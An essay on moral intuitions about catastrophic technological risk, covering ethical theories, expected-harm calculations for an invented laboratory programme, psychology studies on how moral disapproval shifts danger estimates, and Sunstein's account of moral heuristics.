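# Moral intuitions and judgement about catastrophic technological risk

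## The questions and the terms

Some technologies could kill very large numbers of people if they went badly wrong. Commonly discussed examples are nuclear power, research on dangerous pathogens and advanced artificial intelligence. Risk analysts usually ask how probable an accident is and how many people it would kill. The public also argues about whether the builders have any right to expose everyone else to the danger, whether anybody agreed to it, and whether the company in charge is honest. People form moral reactions to such questions quickly and hold them confidently. These reactions may distort people's picture of the danger, or they may be responses to something that a casualty estimate leaves out. The same reaction could do both, and explaining how requires a few definitions.

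### Consequences, constraints, character and intuition

Consequentialism is the view that acts, rules or policies are right or wrong only because of how good or bad their results are. A consequentialist deciding whether to build a nuclear power station would compare how many people it and a coal plant would probably kill, and what else each would do for people's lives. If the government had once promised the town that it would never build there, a classic utilitarian would count that promise only through the effects of breaking it, such as the unhappiness of the people who relied on it (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Consequentialism*).

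Consequentialists disagree about which results count. Suppose engineers send a heavy load over a bridge that has a 50% chance of collapsing, and the bridge holds. If only actual results matter, the engineers acted rightly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) describes this verdict as contrary to common moral intuitions. Most discussion of dangerous technology therefore uses expected results, which weight each possible outcome by its probability. Many consequentialists also deny that people should calculate expected results before every decision. Some of them take a two-level view, on which people should follow simple moral rules in practice, and the results of following those rules justify them.

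Deontologists think that some acts are wrong even when they would produce the best results. McNaughton and Rawling (2011), in *Deontological ethics*, call such moral restrictions "constraints", and they set aside duties that come from special relationships, such as a parent's. For example, a company could run an untested reactor beside a town whose residents have refused it, and collect safety data that would save more lives than the reactor puts at risk. Someone who thinks the company still must not run the reactor is applying a constraint. Recent forum posts use the term "deontological bar" for the same thing.

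A virtue judgement is a judgement of an agent's character or motives. An example is "That seed company hid a bad field trial, so it is dishonest." A person can make this judgement and still think the company's genetically modified maize is perfectly safe to eat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003) defines a virtue as a deeply entrenched disposition to notice, value, feel and choose in characteristic ways. It adds that crediting someone with a virtue from a single act would be reckless, especially without knowing the person's reasons. The same caution ought to apply to vices.

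One influential account, set out in Bedke's *Intuitionism in Ethics*, treats an intuition as a state in which something seems true, as a stick half under water seems bent. An intuition can be mistaken, and the person who has it may end up not believing it. Psychologists often use the word more loosely, for any fast and automatic response. Bedke warns that this use includes hunches and impulses in which no particular claim seems true. The looser use is hard to avoid when the evidence comes from psychology, so here a "non-consequentialist intuition" means a judgement, felt without working it out, that something matters morally apart from its results. For example, a woman has such an intuition if she hears that a laboratory plans to release modified mosquitoes over her district without asking anyone, and finds this wrong before thinking about the effects.

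### Risk and expected harm

In ordinary speech, a risk is something bad that might happen. Risk analysts usually use the word to mean the probability of the bad event multiplied by a measure of its severity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on risk, this usage entered the field with the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, an influential analysis of accidents at nuclear plants. A clearer name for this quantity is *expected harm*, or expected deaths when severity is measured in deaths. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* points out that numerical comparisons of nuclear energy with fossil fuels usually rely on it.

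A catastrophic risk is a chance, possibly a tiny one, of enormous harm. There is no natural cut-off, but millions of deaths from one cause would qualify under any reasonable definition. Expected harm alone does not identify these risks. A 1 in 100 chance of ten deaths and a 1 in 10 million chance of a million deaths both amount to 0.1 expected deaths, but only the second is a catastrophic risk.

The product also leaves out who exposes whom. Risk imposition means exposing other people to a chance of harm, whether or not the harm happens. Shrader-Frechette (1998), in *Risk*, contrasts the danger from a liquefied natural gas facility, which its neighbours mostly did not choose, with the danger from a fatty diet, which people choose more freely. Intention matters too. The Stanford entry compares throwing a brick at a person with throwing one off a high building without checking whether anyone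 is below. A probability calculation does not obviously capture the moral difference between these acts.

### The laboratory example

An invented case helps to keep all this apart. A laboratory proposes a research programme that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 10 million people. Its expected benefit is 50,000 lives saved, say through better vaccines. Expected deaths are

1/1,000 × 10,000,000 = 10,000,

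so on expected lives alone the programme comes out 40,000 ahead. To find the probability *p* at which the two sides balance, set *p* × 10,000,000 equal to 50,000. That gives *p* = 0.005, or 1 in 200. The official estimate could be too low by a factor of almost five and the programme would still save more lives than it cost, on average.

| Probability of disaster | Expected deaths | Expected lives saved, minus expected deaths |
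|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | +49,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | +40,000 |
| 1 in 200 | 50,000 | 0 |
| 1 in 50 | 200,000 | −150,000 |

The figure of 10,000 deaths is an average across two possible outcomes, and neither outcome has that death toll. The disaster is overwhelmingly likely not to happen, but if it does, 10 million people will die.

People often answer three questions about the programme together. The first is how likely the disaster is. This is a question of fact, and the relevant evidence is containment records, the history of leaks at similar sites, and the biology of the pathogen. The second is whether the programme is permissible, which is a moral question that the facts alone do not settle. The third is whether the people running it can be trusted. This question is mixed, because answering it requires both a prediction of how they will behave and a verdict on their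 character.

The same fact can legitimately bear on both the moral and the factual question. If the directors concealed two earlier leaks, anyone who relied on their figure of 1 in 1,000 has good reason to raise it, and raising it past 1 in 200 would reverse the result of the calculation. A moral judgement about the programme is not itself evidence about the risk. The programme may be wrong because nobody asked the public for its consent, but the lack of consent does not by itself make a pathogen more likely to escape. Many people reason as though it did. Psychologists use the term moral coherence for the tendency to adjust beliefs about an act's effects to fit one's view of the act itself.

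### Refusing with and without a mistake

Consider four people who would turn the programme down.

A priest accepts both figures. He thinks nobody may gamble with the lives of millions of people without their consent, and the 50,000 do not change his mind.

An insurer also accepts the figures and cares only about outcomes, but she gives extra weight to avoiding the worst one. Philosophers of risk distinguish this caution, which is a way of choosing, from pessimism, which is a belief that bad outcomes are more probable than the evidence suggests. Strict maximisers of expected value cannot give the worst outcome extra weight. If every death counts the same, they have to prefer a 1 in 100,000 chance that fifty people die to a 1 in 1,000 chance that one person does, because the expected deaths are 0.0005 against 0.001. The Stanford entry on risk treats the opposite preference as reasonable, and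 notes that even a utilitarian, in a wide sense of the word, could adopt a different rule for uncertain outcomes.

A former employee puts the chance of disaster at 1 in 50 because she watched managers cover up leaks. Her number may be wrong, but she based it on evidence.

A neighbour also puts it at 1 in 50. He has seen no records and knows none of the staff. He finds the enterprise arrogant, and he feels sure that something so arrogant will end in disaster.

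Only the neighbour's refusal rests on a distortion, meaning an error in a factual judgement caused by something that is not evidence on the matter. By his figure, the programme would cause 150,000 more deaths than it prevents, so he seems to be rejecting it on a simple count of lives, and arguing with him about consent would be a waste of time. It would be more useful to ask what he would say if the figure were 1 in a million. That would remove his stated reason but not, or not obviously, the priest's. Real people are harder to sort because they tend to offer both reasons together and may not know which one motivates them.

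Supporters of the programme can make the neighbour's mistake in reverse. Someone who admires the scientists and concludes from their good intentions that the chance must be 1 in a million has distorted the estimate just as badly. Her verdict matches the result of the calculation at the true probability only by luck.

Moral disputes often involve both facts and values. Bedke describes two people who disagree about boiling lobsters alive only because they disagree about whether lobsters feel pain. Other people agree on every fact and on which considerations matter, but disagree about how much weight to give them, such as how heavily killing one person counts against saving five.

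### Two standards of bias

In a book on bias, Thomas Kelly defines it as a systematic departure from a norm or standard of correctness. People judge moral intuitions about risk by two different standards, and often shift from one to the other when they call an intuition biased.

One standard that all sides accept is accuracy about facts. The priest gains nothing from believing that the disaster is more likely than it is, since his objection never depended on the number. However, inaccuracy alone does not amount to bias. A critical review of Kelly's book *Bias* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out that people who once believed that the sun goes round the earth were following the evidence they had, so they were wrong but not biased. In the reviewer's opinion, a repeated mistake is not enough either, because a basketball referee who misapplies the same rule against both teams is incompetent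 rather than biased. These objections seem right, and they explain why the definition of distortion has to mention the cause of the error. If the laboratory's safety tests were misleading and a careful inspector believed them, the inspector's estimate is false but undistorted.

The other standard is giving the right moral verdict, and people disagree about which verdict is right. A consequentialist who goes by expected lives will tell the priest that his scruple loses 40,000 of them. She might add that his rule against gambling with other people's lives may be good in general but has misfired here. A misfire is a case in which a generally sound moral rule gives the wrong verdict. Whether the laboratory case is a misfire depends on which moral view is true.

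Deontologists give different answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) distinguishes absolutists, who think a constraint holds whatever the consequences, from threshold deontologists, who think it gives way once the consequences of obeying it are bad enough. A threshold deontologist might forbid torturing one innocent person to save two others but allow it to save a thousand. Nobody has a satisfactory account of where the threshold lies or why it isn't slightly higher. An absolutist who shares the priest's rule will therefore say that he judged correctly, while a threshold deontologist will ask whether the lives forgone are enough to override the rule, and may have no principled way to decide.

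If an experiment shows that people's probability estimates move with something irrelevant to the probability, researchers can therefore call that a distortion without relying on a moral theory. To show that people who refuse the programme have made a moral error, they also need a moral premise, and a critic is entitled to ask them to state it.

### Justified, reliable and correct

An intuition can also be good or bad in several respects. It is justified if the person has adequate grounds for relying on it, reliable if the process that produces it usually gives true verdicts over some range of cases, and correct if its verdict in the present case is true.

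Philosophers disagree about how much justification requires. Under Michael Huemer's principle of phenomenal conservatism, a belief has some justification if you hold it because it seems true to you, though later evidence can defeat that justification. Bedke notes that on this principle even someone whom a demon deceives about everything has justified beliefs, though none of them is accurate. Some philosophers think this standard is too easy to meet and require that the belief come from a reliable process.

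Judgements can also, it seems, be reliable without being justified. The critic in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews imagines a man who has an inborn sense of direction but no evidence that he has it. When blindfolded and spun around, the man points north ten times out of ten. The critic argues that the man is no more rational in trusting where he points than a lucky guesser would be. Kelly, as the critic reads him, would credit the man with knowledge.

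Suppose that the rule "do not expose strangers to deadly danger without their consent" gives the right verdict in 95 of every 100 cases where people apply it. The rule is then reliable, and the priest has good grounds for it, but his verdict is wrong if the laboratory is one of the other five cases. The neighbour's refusal could be correct even though his estimate is distorted and his stated reason is bad, because the priest's rule may give the right verdict in this case.

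A figure like 95 in 100 also depends on which cases were counted. A rule learned from reckless driving and dumped chemicals might work very well in those cases but poorly for a 1 in 1,000 chance of 10 million deaths, a kind of case almost nobody has faced. Moral intuitions are also hard to check. We can check the blindfolded man with a compass, but we have to test a moral intuition against other moral judgements, which may share its faults.

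## How moral disapproval changes estimates of danger

Someone might put the chance of a laboratory disaster at 1 in 50 because the project seems arrogant. Psychologists have studied people who reason in much the same way. They usually describe a situation in several versions, with the same physical details but different moral ones, and ask participants how dangerous it is. The answers tend to vary between versions, but it is less clear how much this matters or whether the participants are making a mistake.

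### Moral coherence step by step

Liu, Wojcik and Ditto, in *Moral Coherence Processes and Denial of Moral Complexity*, describe moral coherence as a way of resolving a conflict. A person feels that an act is wrong in itself but also sees that it would have better results than the alternative. Holding both thoughts is uncomfortable, and the moral feeling is hard to argue away because it arrives quickly and without visible reasons. Her beliefs about results are easier to change, so she begins to see the act's costs as larger or more probable and its benefits as more doubtful, until the act seems both wrong and harmful.

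Suppose a woman shares the priest's principle but also cares about the 40,000 lives that the laboratory would save on balance. If she comes to think that 1 in 1,000 is naive and 1 in 100 is closer to the truth, expected deaths rise to 100,000. The programme would then be expected to kill 50,000 more people than it saves, so she no longer feels a conflict or has to defend giving up lives for the sake of a rule. She has learned nothing new about the pathogen or the containment, though the new figure may feel to her like ordinary realism about laboratories.

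The pressure to make moral and factual beliefs agree can also produce good reasoning. Someone might learn from leak records that a programme's risk really is 1 in 100, and condemn the programme for that reason. A survey that finds moral disapproval and high risk estimates in the same people therefore can't show which came first.

### Dilemmas, policies and an essay

In a well-known philosophical puzzle, a runaway trolley will kill several workmen unless someone pushes a large man off a footbridge into its path. Philosophers normally stipulate that his body would stop the trolley. *What Dilemma?* (Liu and Ditto, 2013) reports experiments in which people who thought it immoral to push him also thought the push was less likely to work and expected him to suffer more pain.

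Liu and Ditto asked more than 1,500 people about capital punishment, embryonic stem cell research, harsh interrogation and condom education in high schools. Participants first rated how right or wrong each policy was regardless of its effects, then judged its harms and benefits. On all four issues, people who found a policy more wrong in itself expected it to do more harm and less good, and very few thought a policy was wrong but useful.

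Moral disapproval could accompany beliefs about harm because the beliefs cause the disapproval. Someone may condemn the death penalty because he believes that it kills innocent people and deters nobody, and still report that condemnation when a questionnaire tells him to ignore the effects. To rule this out, Liu and Ditto changed the moral view first. They measured participants' beliefs about capital punishment, gave each of them an essay arguing that it was inherently right or inherently wrong, and measured the beliefs again. Neither essay mentioned deterrence, wrongful convictions or any other effect. Participants who read the essay against the death penalty came to think it more likely to kill innocent people and less likely to prevent crime, while those who read the essay in favour moved the opposite way.

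This experiment is the best evidence that a moral view can cause a factual belief. The essays may have just reminded participants of facts they already associated with one side, but recalling only those facts would still distort their estimates.

Moral and factual beliefs were more closely aligned among people with strong moral convictions, people who considered themselves well informed, and political conservatives. The difference between conservatives and liberals was modest, and the alignment was significant among liberals too. In a commentary on the paper, the Cultural Cognition Project, a research group that studies how group values shape beliefs about risk, argues that cost-benefit arguments usually depend on disputed forecasts and patchy evidence, which people can interpret to fit the conclusion they want. People who are good at deliberate reasoning may be better at doing this, and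 the group cites its own finding that greater science comprehension goes with more division along cultural lines. The woman in the laboratory example made her mistake in estimating costs and benefits, and her moral rule may still be sound.

People also apply moral principles selectively. *What is right is right* (Ringel, Rodriguez and Ditto, 2018) describes an experiment in which participants decided whether to sacrifice one man to save 100 others. Some read about a Black man and 100 members of the New York Philharmonic, others about a White man and 100 members of the Harlem Jazz Orchestra. Liberals were more willing to sacrifice the White man, and less inclined in his case to say that killing a person is never justified. Conservatives' answers differed less between the two versions, but in a related study they forgave accidental civilian deaths more readily when American forces caused them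 than when Iraqi forces did. Someone who opposes a laboratory on principle, without changing their estimate of its danger, may therefore still have chosen the principle after reaching the verdict.

In January 2020, the economists Barron, Becker and Huck tested the link between values and beliefs in an experiment whose analysis plan they had registered in advance. *Motivated Political Reasoning* (2022) gives the size of the nationally representative American sample as 1,500 in the abstract and 1,863 in the description of the design. All participants rated the likelihood of factual statements about migration, animal welfare, gender equality, abortion, prostitution and same-sex marriage, such as "Animals feel less pain than humans." One group first said how far they agreed with moral statements on the same topics, such as "It is wrong to eat animals." The moral questions contained no new information,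 so they should have had no effect on the factual answers.

Overall, the two groups' factual beliefs were almost identical. But when Barron and colleagues divided participants by political leaning, as planned, they found that the moral questions had pushed people on the left and right towards their own party's average belief. This shift was nearly as large as the original gap between left and right. In another part of the experiment, participants answered knowing that they would later decide whether to donate money to related charities. They did not shift towards beliefs that would have made it easier to keep the money. Values therefore seem to have influenced beliefs more than money did, but because people moved towards their party's view, political loyalty may explain the shift just as well as private moral conviction does.

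### Children, lifts and falling coins

Public disputes over technology usually start with physical danger, which none of this research was about. The studies that come closest began with the case of Harrell, a low-paid single mother whom people called criminally negligent for letting her daughter do something relatively safe. In an interview titled *Why do we judge parents for putting kids at perceived but unreal risk* (WGBH, 2016), one of the researchers recalled that people's objections seemed to be moral, about how mothers should behave, but that they "were using the language of risk and danger."

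*No Child Left Alone* (Thomas, Stanford and Sarnecka, 2016) reports six studies in which participants read about a parent who had left a child alone, then estimated the danger to the child. The child's age, the place and the length of the absence stayed the same, and only the reason for the parent's absence changed. According to an NPR report quoted in Boing Boing's *Hover-parenting is all about moral superiority, not protecting kids* (2016), participants thought the child was in significantly greater danger if the parent had gone to meet a lover than if the absence was unintentional, with other reasons in between. The estimates were very high throughout, and Scientific American reported that the most common answer was 10, the top of the scale.

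The journal later published a *Correction* to the article, and one set of studies about parents would be weak support for a general claim anyway. O'Connor, Relihan and colleagues (2023) studied a different danger in *Moral Judgments Impact Perceived Risks From COVID-19 Exposure*. They had noticed that a Texas Medical Association chart from July 2020 ranked going to the beach as riskier than sitting in a doctor's waiting room, although experts already knew that outdoor spaces were safer. They suspected that the chart confused how risky an activity was with whether people ought to be doing it.

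In January 2021, 841 Americans read short descriptions of people exposed to COVID-19. In one, Joe gets stuck in a lift for 25 minutes with five strangers. Depending on the version, he is on his way to restore an elderly neighbour's air conditioning in dangerous heat, to send an important work document, or to buy cocaine. Participants rated his risk of infection from 1 to 10. Other descriptions varied whether the exposure was deliberate. For example, Olivia spends two minutes in a small room with twelve friends, either because she chose to drop in on a party or because her roommate had organised it without telling her.

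Readers rated the risk higher when people had bad reasons for being exposed than when they had good ones, but the difference was tiny, at about a tenth of a standard deviation. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a random reader of a version with a bad reason would give a higher rating than a random reader of a version with a good reason about 53 times in 100, compared with 50 if the reasons made no difference. Deliberate exposure raised the ratings by a similar amount. The importance of the errand had no significant effect once O'Connor and colleagues took its morality into account. Many of the ratings were near the top of the scale, which may have hidden part of the effect.

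Relihan-Johnson's master's thesis, *What's Wrong is Wrisky* (2018), reports a larger effect. Its 595 participants, visitors to a website about moral psychology, read several stories, including one about a coin falling from an amusement park ride. On average, participants put the chance that the coin would hit someone at 17% if the rider had tried to stop it from flying off or had not known it was in his pocket. The average was 28% if he had thrown it hoping to hit somebody.

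These results come from overlapping groups of researchers. Thomas, Stanford and Relihan all co-wrote the Covid study, as did Peter Ditto, who supervised Relihan's thesis. A separate group, Shane Timmons and colleagues, gave 800 people similar stories about breaking social distancing rules, as Science News described in *Moral judgments about an activity's COVID-19 risk can lead people astray*. Participants judged the risk of infection to be lower when a person had a serious medical or psychological reason for going out. O'Connor and colleagues think a moral effect may explain that result too, although Timmons and colleagues did not set out to vary morality.

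### Are the participants making a mistake?

The participants may be drawing sensible conclusions from limited information. A parent who leaves a child alone to meet a lover may be careless in other ways, and might have left the stove on. A company's record of concealment affects how far its safety figures can be trusted, so a stranger's bad motives could reasonably count as evidence of danger too.

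This explanation fits some of the stories uncomfortably well. A rider who throws a coin to hit someone will presumably aim it. In another of Relihan-Johnson's stories, a doctor prescribes an experimental drug, in one version because he thinks it is the best option for the patient and in another because he wants a job with the manufacturer. Participants thought side effects were more likely when he wanted the job. They may well have been right, since he had less reason to check whether the drug suited the patient. O'Connor and colleagues admit a similar problem in their own work, since readers might imagine that a cocaine buyer lives in a different sort of building, with neighbours who are more likely to be infected. They add that it is hard to tell whether this thought led people to give a higher estimate or whether they made it up afterwards to justify one.

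Participants' judgements about deliberate and accidental absence are harder to explain as good inference. A parent who plans to leave a child alone can go over the safety rules, say when she will be back and make sure the child has a phone. Newsday's *Where are their parents?* argues on these grounds that children left on purpose are almost certainly safer than children left by accident, but participants judged the opposite. This doesn't settle what they inferred about a parent who was meeting a lover, because meeting a lover and going to work are both deliberate. The death penalty essays avoid the problem because they described no careless person from whom readers could infer anything.

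Another possibility is that people did not believe their own ratings. Someone who disapproves of a mother and has only a danger scale to fill in might circle 10 to condemn her. Thomas and her colleagues therefore asked some participants to judge separately whether the mother had done something wrong, expecting this to lower the danger ratings. According to Harriman and Ashbach, who reported the study for the university, it made the effect of disapproval on the risk estimates even stronger. Participants judged even involuntary absence somewhat wrong, giving it an average rating of 3.05 on a 10-point scale. The stronger effect counts against the idea that the danger ratings were only a way to express condemnation. It fits well with Barron and colleagues' finding that people's beliefs shift once a question has brought their values to mind.

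One earlier experiment suggests that moral disapproval may not change how likely people really think harm is. Relihan-Johnson asked 410 people to rate the chance of a bad outcome and to imagine betting up to $100 that it would happen. Deliberate wrongdoing raised the average rating from 3.29 to 3.77 on a 7-point scale, but the average bet was about $5.90 in both cases. If participants had really thought the harm was more likely, they should have bet more. This is weak evidence, because the money was imaginary and the bets were so small that there was little room for a difference, but the experiment would be well worth repeating with real money.

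### Feelings as a shortcut

Moral coherence explains cases where people feel a conflict because an act may be wrong and still do some good, as with the death penalty or the footbridge dilemma. It is a less natural explanation of the case of a parent who leaves a child alone to meet a lover, because the meeting has no great public benefit that an observer would need to explain away.

According to the *affect heuristic*, people judge both the risks and the benefits of a thing by how they feel about it. This explanation does not require any conflict. Relihan-Johnson traces the idea to Alhakami and Slovic (1994), who found that people with favourable feelings towards an activity tended to rate its risks low and its benefits high, while people with unfavourable feelings did the reverse. Finucane and colleagues (2000) developed it further. On this account, a person who likes nuclear power would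 see it as both safer and more useful than a person who dislikes it would. But safety and usefulness are separate questions, since a very safe reactor design could generate hardly any electricity.

People may also rely on moral disapproval when they estimate danger because they don't know the actual risk. In *Helicopter Parenting and Moral Causation*, on the blog Bet On It, Bryan Caplan applies Daniel Kahneman's idea that people who can't answer a hard question often answer an easier one without noticing. Few people know how likely an unattended child is to come to harm, but nearly everyone has an opinion of the parent and may use it to judge the risk.

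O'Connor and colleagues also mention the belief that the world is just and bad things happen to people who deserve them. This belief might explain why a cocaine buyer seems more likely to catch Covid. It does little to explain the laboratory case, because the victims would be strangers. O'Connor and colleagues did not design their study to separate these explanations, and they think several could operate at once.

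### Approval can hide danger

All these accounts imply that approving of something should make it look safer. Readers of the essay in favour of the death penalty, for example, became less worried about executing innocent people. Liu, Wojcik and Ditto also describe an experiment by Ames and Lee (2015) in which participants read that interrogators had foiled a terrorist plot using both coerced and uncoerced information. Participants who found harsh interrogation morally acceptable thought the coerced information was more valuable.

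The stories about physical danger give weaker evidence that good motives lower estimates of risk. O'Connor and colleagues found that good reasons for exposure lowered risk ratings by only 0.04 of a standard deviation compared with neutral reasons, which was not statistically significant. Relihan-Johnson found that good intentions did not significantly lower the estimated risk in any of six stories. People seem to raise their estimates of danger when they disapprove of someone's motives, but not to lower them when they approve.

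But the apparent one-sidedness in the Covid study could just mean that its good reasons, such as helping a neighbour with her air conditioning, had a weaker moral effect than its bad ones, such as buying cocaine. Compared with neutral reasons, the good ones improved participants' moral ratings by 0.39 of a standard deviation, while the bad ones worsened them by 0.77. The bad reasons also moved the risk ratings by roughly twice as much. This explanation fits the coin story less easily, because participants thought better of the rider who tried to stop the coin than of the one who knew nothing about it, but gave both the same 17%.

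If approval does work this way, the admirer who trusts the laboratory because its scientists mean well could do great damage. If she puts the chance of disaster at 1 in 1,000 when it is 1 in 100, she will support a programme that on average kills more people than it saves. Her error is as large as that of the woman who raised the figure to escape her conflict, but people are unlikely to accuse her of being emotional.

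### When people think a belief is morally allowed

*Morality justifies motivated reasoning in the folk ethics of belief* (Cusimano and Lombrozo, 2020) gives some reason to doubt that people would correct these errors if someone pointed them out. In three studies, participants judged what other people ought to believe in everyday situations where the evidence conflicted with a moral obligation, such as when deciding whether a friend is guilty of a crime. Participants often treated the moral consideration as a legitimate reason for a belief that the evidence did not support.

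Cusimano and Lombrozo found two ways in which moral considerations affected what participants thought someone should believe. Sometimes participants changed how much evidence they required, so that a loyal friend needed less proof to believe in someone's innocence than in his guilt. Sometimes they accepted that the evidence for a belief was poor but recommended it anyway because it was morally better.

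A critic of the laboratory might likewise feel that taking the official 1 in 1,000 at face value would betray the people at risk, and so accept a much higher figure on thin evidence. She could instead demand safeguards out of caution, as the insurer might, without changing the figure. However, the participants in these studies were judging other people's beliefs, and, according to PsyPost's report on the research, people may approve of motivated belief in situations where they seldom practise it.

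### From a lift to a pandemic

The distortions in these stories would not change many decisions about the laboratory. A rating from 1 to 10 cannot be converted into a probability, but the coin story used percentages, and malice raised the estimate by a factor of about 1.6. The same factor would turn the laboratory's 1 in 1,000 into roughly 1 in 620, and the programme would still be expected to save about 34,000 lives on balance. The estimate would have to rise fivefold from 1 in 1,000 to reverse that result.

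The shifts may well be larger for catastrophic risks. Most people have some experience of coins, lifts and children, which limits what they can believe about them. But few people have a feel for the difference between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 200, and a disaster that has never happened leaves no record to check against. Moral convictions about projects that carry such risks can also be much stronger than anyone's opinion of Joe, and Liu and Ditto found that moral and factual beliefs aligned more closely where conviction was strong. Even small shifts could matter in a public decision, because a shared moral reaction pushes everyone who has it in the same direction, whereas unrelated errors would largely cancel out in a large population.

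It is less clear whether moral disapproval changes the estimates of people who assess such risks professionally. In one of Relihan-Johnson's stories, participants judged whether a man would miss his flight. The morality of his delay made no significant difference to their answers, possibly because they were concentrating on how long it takes to get through an airport. Having to estimate a probability for every valve and seal might similarly protect a risk analyst from the influence of moral judgement. The Texas chart is a reason not to rely on this, although nobody has shown that moral judgement is what distorted it.

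Relihan-Johnson also asked 277 Californian undergraduates about technologies. The correlation between finding a technology immoral and expecting physical harm from it was 0.60 for nuclear energy and 0.55 for genetically modified food, much stronger than any correlation in the Covid study. These results are the most relevant to catastrophic technology, but they are also the most likely to reflect beliefs about danger shaping moral views, since students may call reactors immoral because they think reactors poison people. Finding out how much of the correlation comes from moral views changing estimates of danger would take an experiment like the one with the death penalty essays, using a purely moral case for or against nuclear power.

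## Moral rules applied beyond the cases they fit

People may also have the facts about a technology right, including how dangerous it is, and still reject it because it breaks a moral rule that has worked well for them elsewhere. Some psychologists and legal scholars think that many objections to technology arise this way, and that the rule often serves no purpose in the case at hand.

### How a rule outlives its purpose

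In 1994 the psychologist Jonathan Baron argued that many non-consequentialist judgements come from rules that people apply too broadly. A pupil who learns to find the area of a rectangle by multiplying base by height, but never learns why this works, may do the same with a triangle and get twice the right answer. People can misapply moral rules in the same way. A child learns not to lie because lies hurt people and destroy trust. After years of following the rule, she stops thinking about the reason, and lying just feels wrong. If a murderer then asks her where his intended victim is hiding, lying may feel just as wrong, even though telling the truth would do far more harm.

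The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Moral Heuristics and Risk* (2010), applies this account to dangerous technologies. He uses "moral heuristic" to mean a simple moral rule that works in most cases but that people also apply to cases it does not fit. People come to treat the rule as a universal principle, so they see anyone who makes an exception as callous, even where the reason for the rule no longer applies. Sunstein also uses this idea to explain why people get angry at companies that weigh lives against costs, and he later asked whether deontology as a whole might be a heuristic.

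The idea comes from research on factual judgement. As Rachlinski (2008) recounts in *Heuristics, Biases, and Philosophy*, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman told people about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who had cared about discrimination as a student. Most thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. They had judged how closely each description resembled Linda instead of how probable it was. Sunstein suggests that people facing a new and difficult moral question likewise ask whether it resembles a familiar wrong.

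One of Sunstein's examples is emissions trading, in which factories buy and sell permits to pollute. The political theorist Michael Sandel objected that trading removes the stigma that pollution deserves. Sunstein thinks Sandel was relying on the rule that nobody should be able to pay for permission to do wrong. The rule makes sense for assault, because the right amount of assault is zero, but some pollution comes from power stations and cars that people have good reason to want. The philosopher Paul Weirich suggested instead that people may see pollution as a failure to cooperate and want it banned, just as they would prefer a no-parking zone outside a hospital to a high parking fee. Sunstein replied that hardly anyone wants to ban all pollution, because that would also ban most electricity. That seems right, but it doesn't answer Sandel's worry about how trading changes people's attitude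 to polluting.

Logic proves that people err in the Linda case, but nothing comparable proves an error here. Sunstein admits that it is hard to find moral errors that people recognise as errors once they think about them. He proposes "weak consequentialism" as a standard, the view that the consequences of laws matter, other things being equal. The legal scholar Matthew Adler pointed out that this standard is too weak to identify such errors. The priest who rejects the laboratory could agree that lost lives matter and add that consent matters more. To show that he is mistaken, Sunstein would have to show that consequences sometimes outweigh such considerations, which is much more controversial. Sunstein conceded that many of his examples fail for people who give consequences very little weight, but he suspected that most people, on reflection, would still agree that their intuitions were wrong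 by their own standards.

It can also be hard to tell a rule of thumb from a principle that someone values for its own sake. Barbara Fried, another legal scholar, gave the example of a small girl who falls down a well. The public will spend millions to rescue her, but refuse to spend a tenth as much on safety measures that would save a hundred people nobody can name. If the only aim is to save as many lives as possible, this is a mistake. But people may also think it inhuman to stand by while a particular child dies, and Fried saw no reason to dismiss that as a failed attempt to save the most lives. She proposed that a rule counts as a principle if people still hold it as an end in itself after examining it carefully alongside their other principles. The priest's rule against gambling with other people's lives might well meet that test.

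Rachlinski observes that Sunstein's heuristics are much narrower than those of Tversky and Kahneman, who described general habits of mind that everyone shares. He welcomes the change, because people differ more in how they make judgements than in how they see or remember. But it also lets a critic invent a new heuristic for any judgement he dislikes. The psychologist Ulrike Hahn and her colleagues add that every moral or legal rule eventually meets an awkward case, so we learn little from an exception alone. The account therefore needs separate support for each rule.

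### Air bags that kill

One of Sunstein's rules is to punish betrayals of trust and never reward them. People are angrier at a babysitter who steals from a family than at a burglar who takes the same amount. The babysitter's theft may also make it hard for the family to trust the next babysitter. Punishing betrayal severely helps protect relationships that people depend on.

In 2003 Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff reported experiments on betrayal aversion, people's dislike of betrayal. Participants chose between two equally priced cars with different air bags. In a serious crash, drivers of Car A had a 2% chance of dying from the impact. Drivers of Car B had a 1% chance of dying from the impact, plus a 0.01% chance of being killed by the air bag. More than two-thirds chose Car A. Participants preferred the smaller risk when the choice was simply between 2% and 1.01%, with no betrayal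 involved, so they had not misunderstood the numbers. Experiments with vaccines and smoke alarms gave similar results.

In 10,000 serious crashes, 200 drivers of Car A would die and 101 drivers of Car B, only one of them because of the air bag. Suppose that a participant counts a death caused by the air bag as *w* ordinary deaths. Car A is then the better choice only if

1% + *w* × 0.01% > 2%,

which means that *w* must be greater than 100.

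Sunstein thinks people are misapplying the rule, since an air bag cannot be disloyal, and that they should buy a safety device if it lowers their total risk. Koehler and Gershoff defended their participants, arguing that a fatal air bag can destroy a family's trust in car makers and safety agencies and make the world feel more dangerous, much as a human betrayal can. They agreed that it would be unreasonable for people to avoid betrayal no matter what they had to give up, but thought that giving up something to avoid it need not be a mistake.

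Sunstein replied that drivers would have to be remarkably altruistic to double their risk of death to spare other people this distress. He also called the defence circular, because air bag deaths do this extra damage only if people already have a special horror of betrayal. The second answer is less convincing, because grief and distrust are real harms even if they come from an irrational feeling, and a government choosing a safety standard ought to count them. But it would be hard to show that these harms outweigh 99 deaths.

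Weirich doubted that people follow this rule, since they accept anaesthetics, which are also meant to help them but occasionally kill. Participants may instead have suspected that a company whose air bags kill people had been careless about the rest of the car. Such a suspicion would not have shown up in the plain choice between percentages, which didn't mention air bags.

If participants believed the figures, they made no factual error. Their choice misapplied a moral rule only if total deaths should decide the matter, which is a moral claim. Sunstein also considered that the choice might not be a moral one, since people may dislike betrayal as they might dislike a colour. To test this, he suggested asking people to choose safety devices for friends or relatives, and he expected much the same result.

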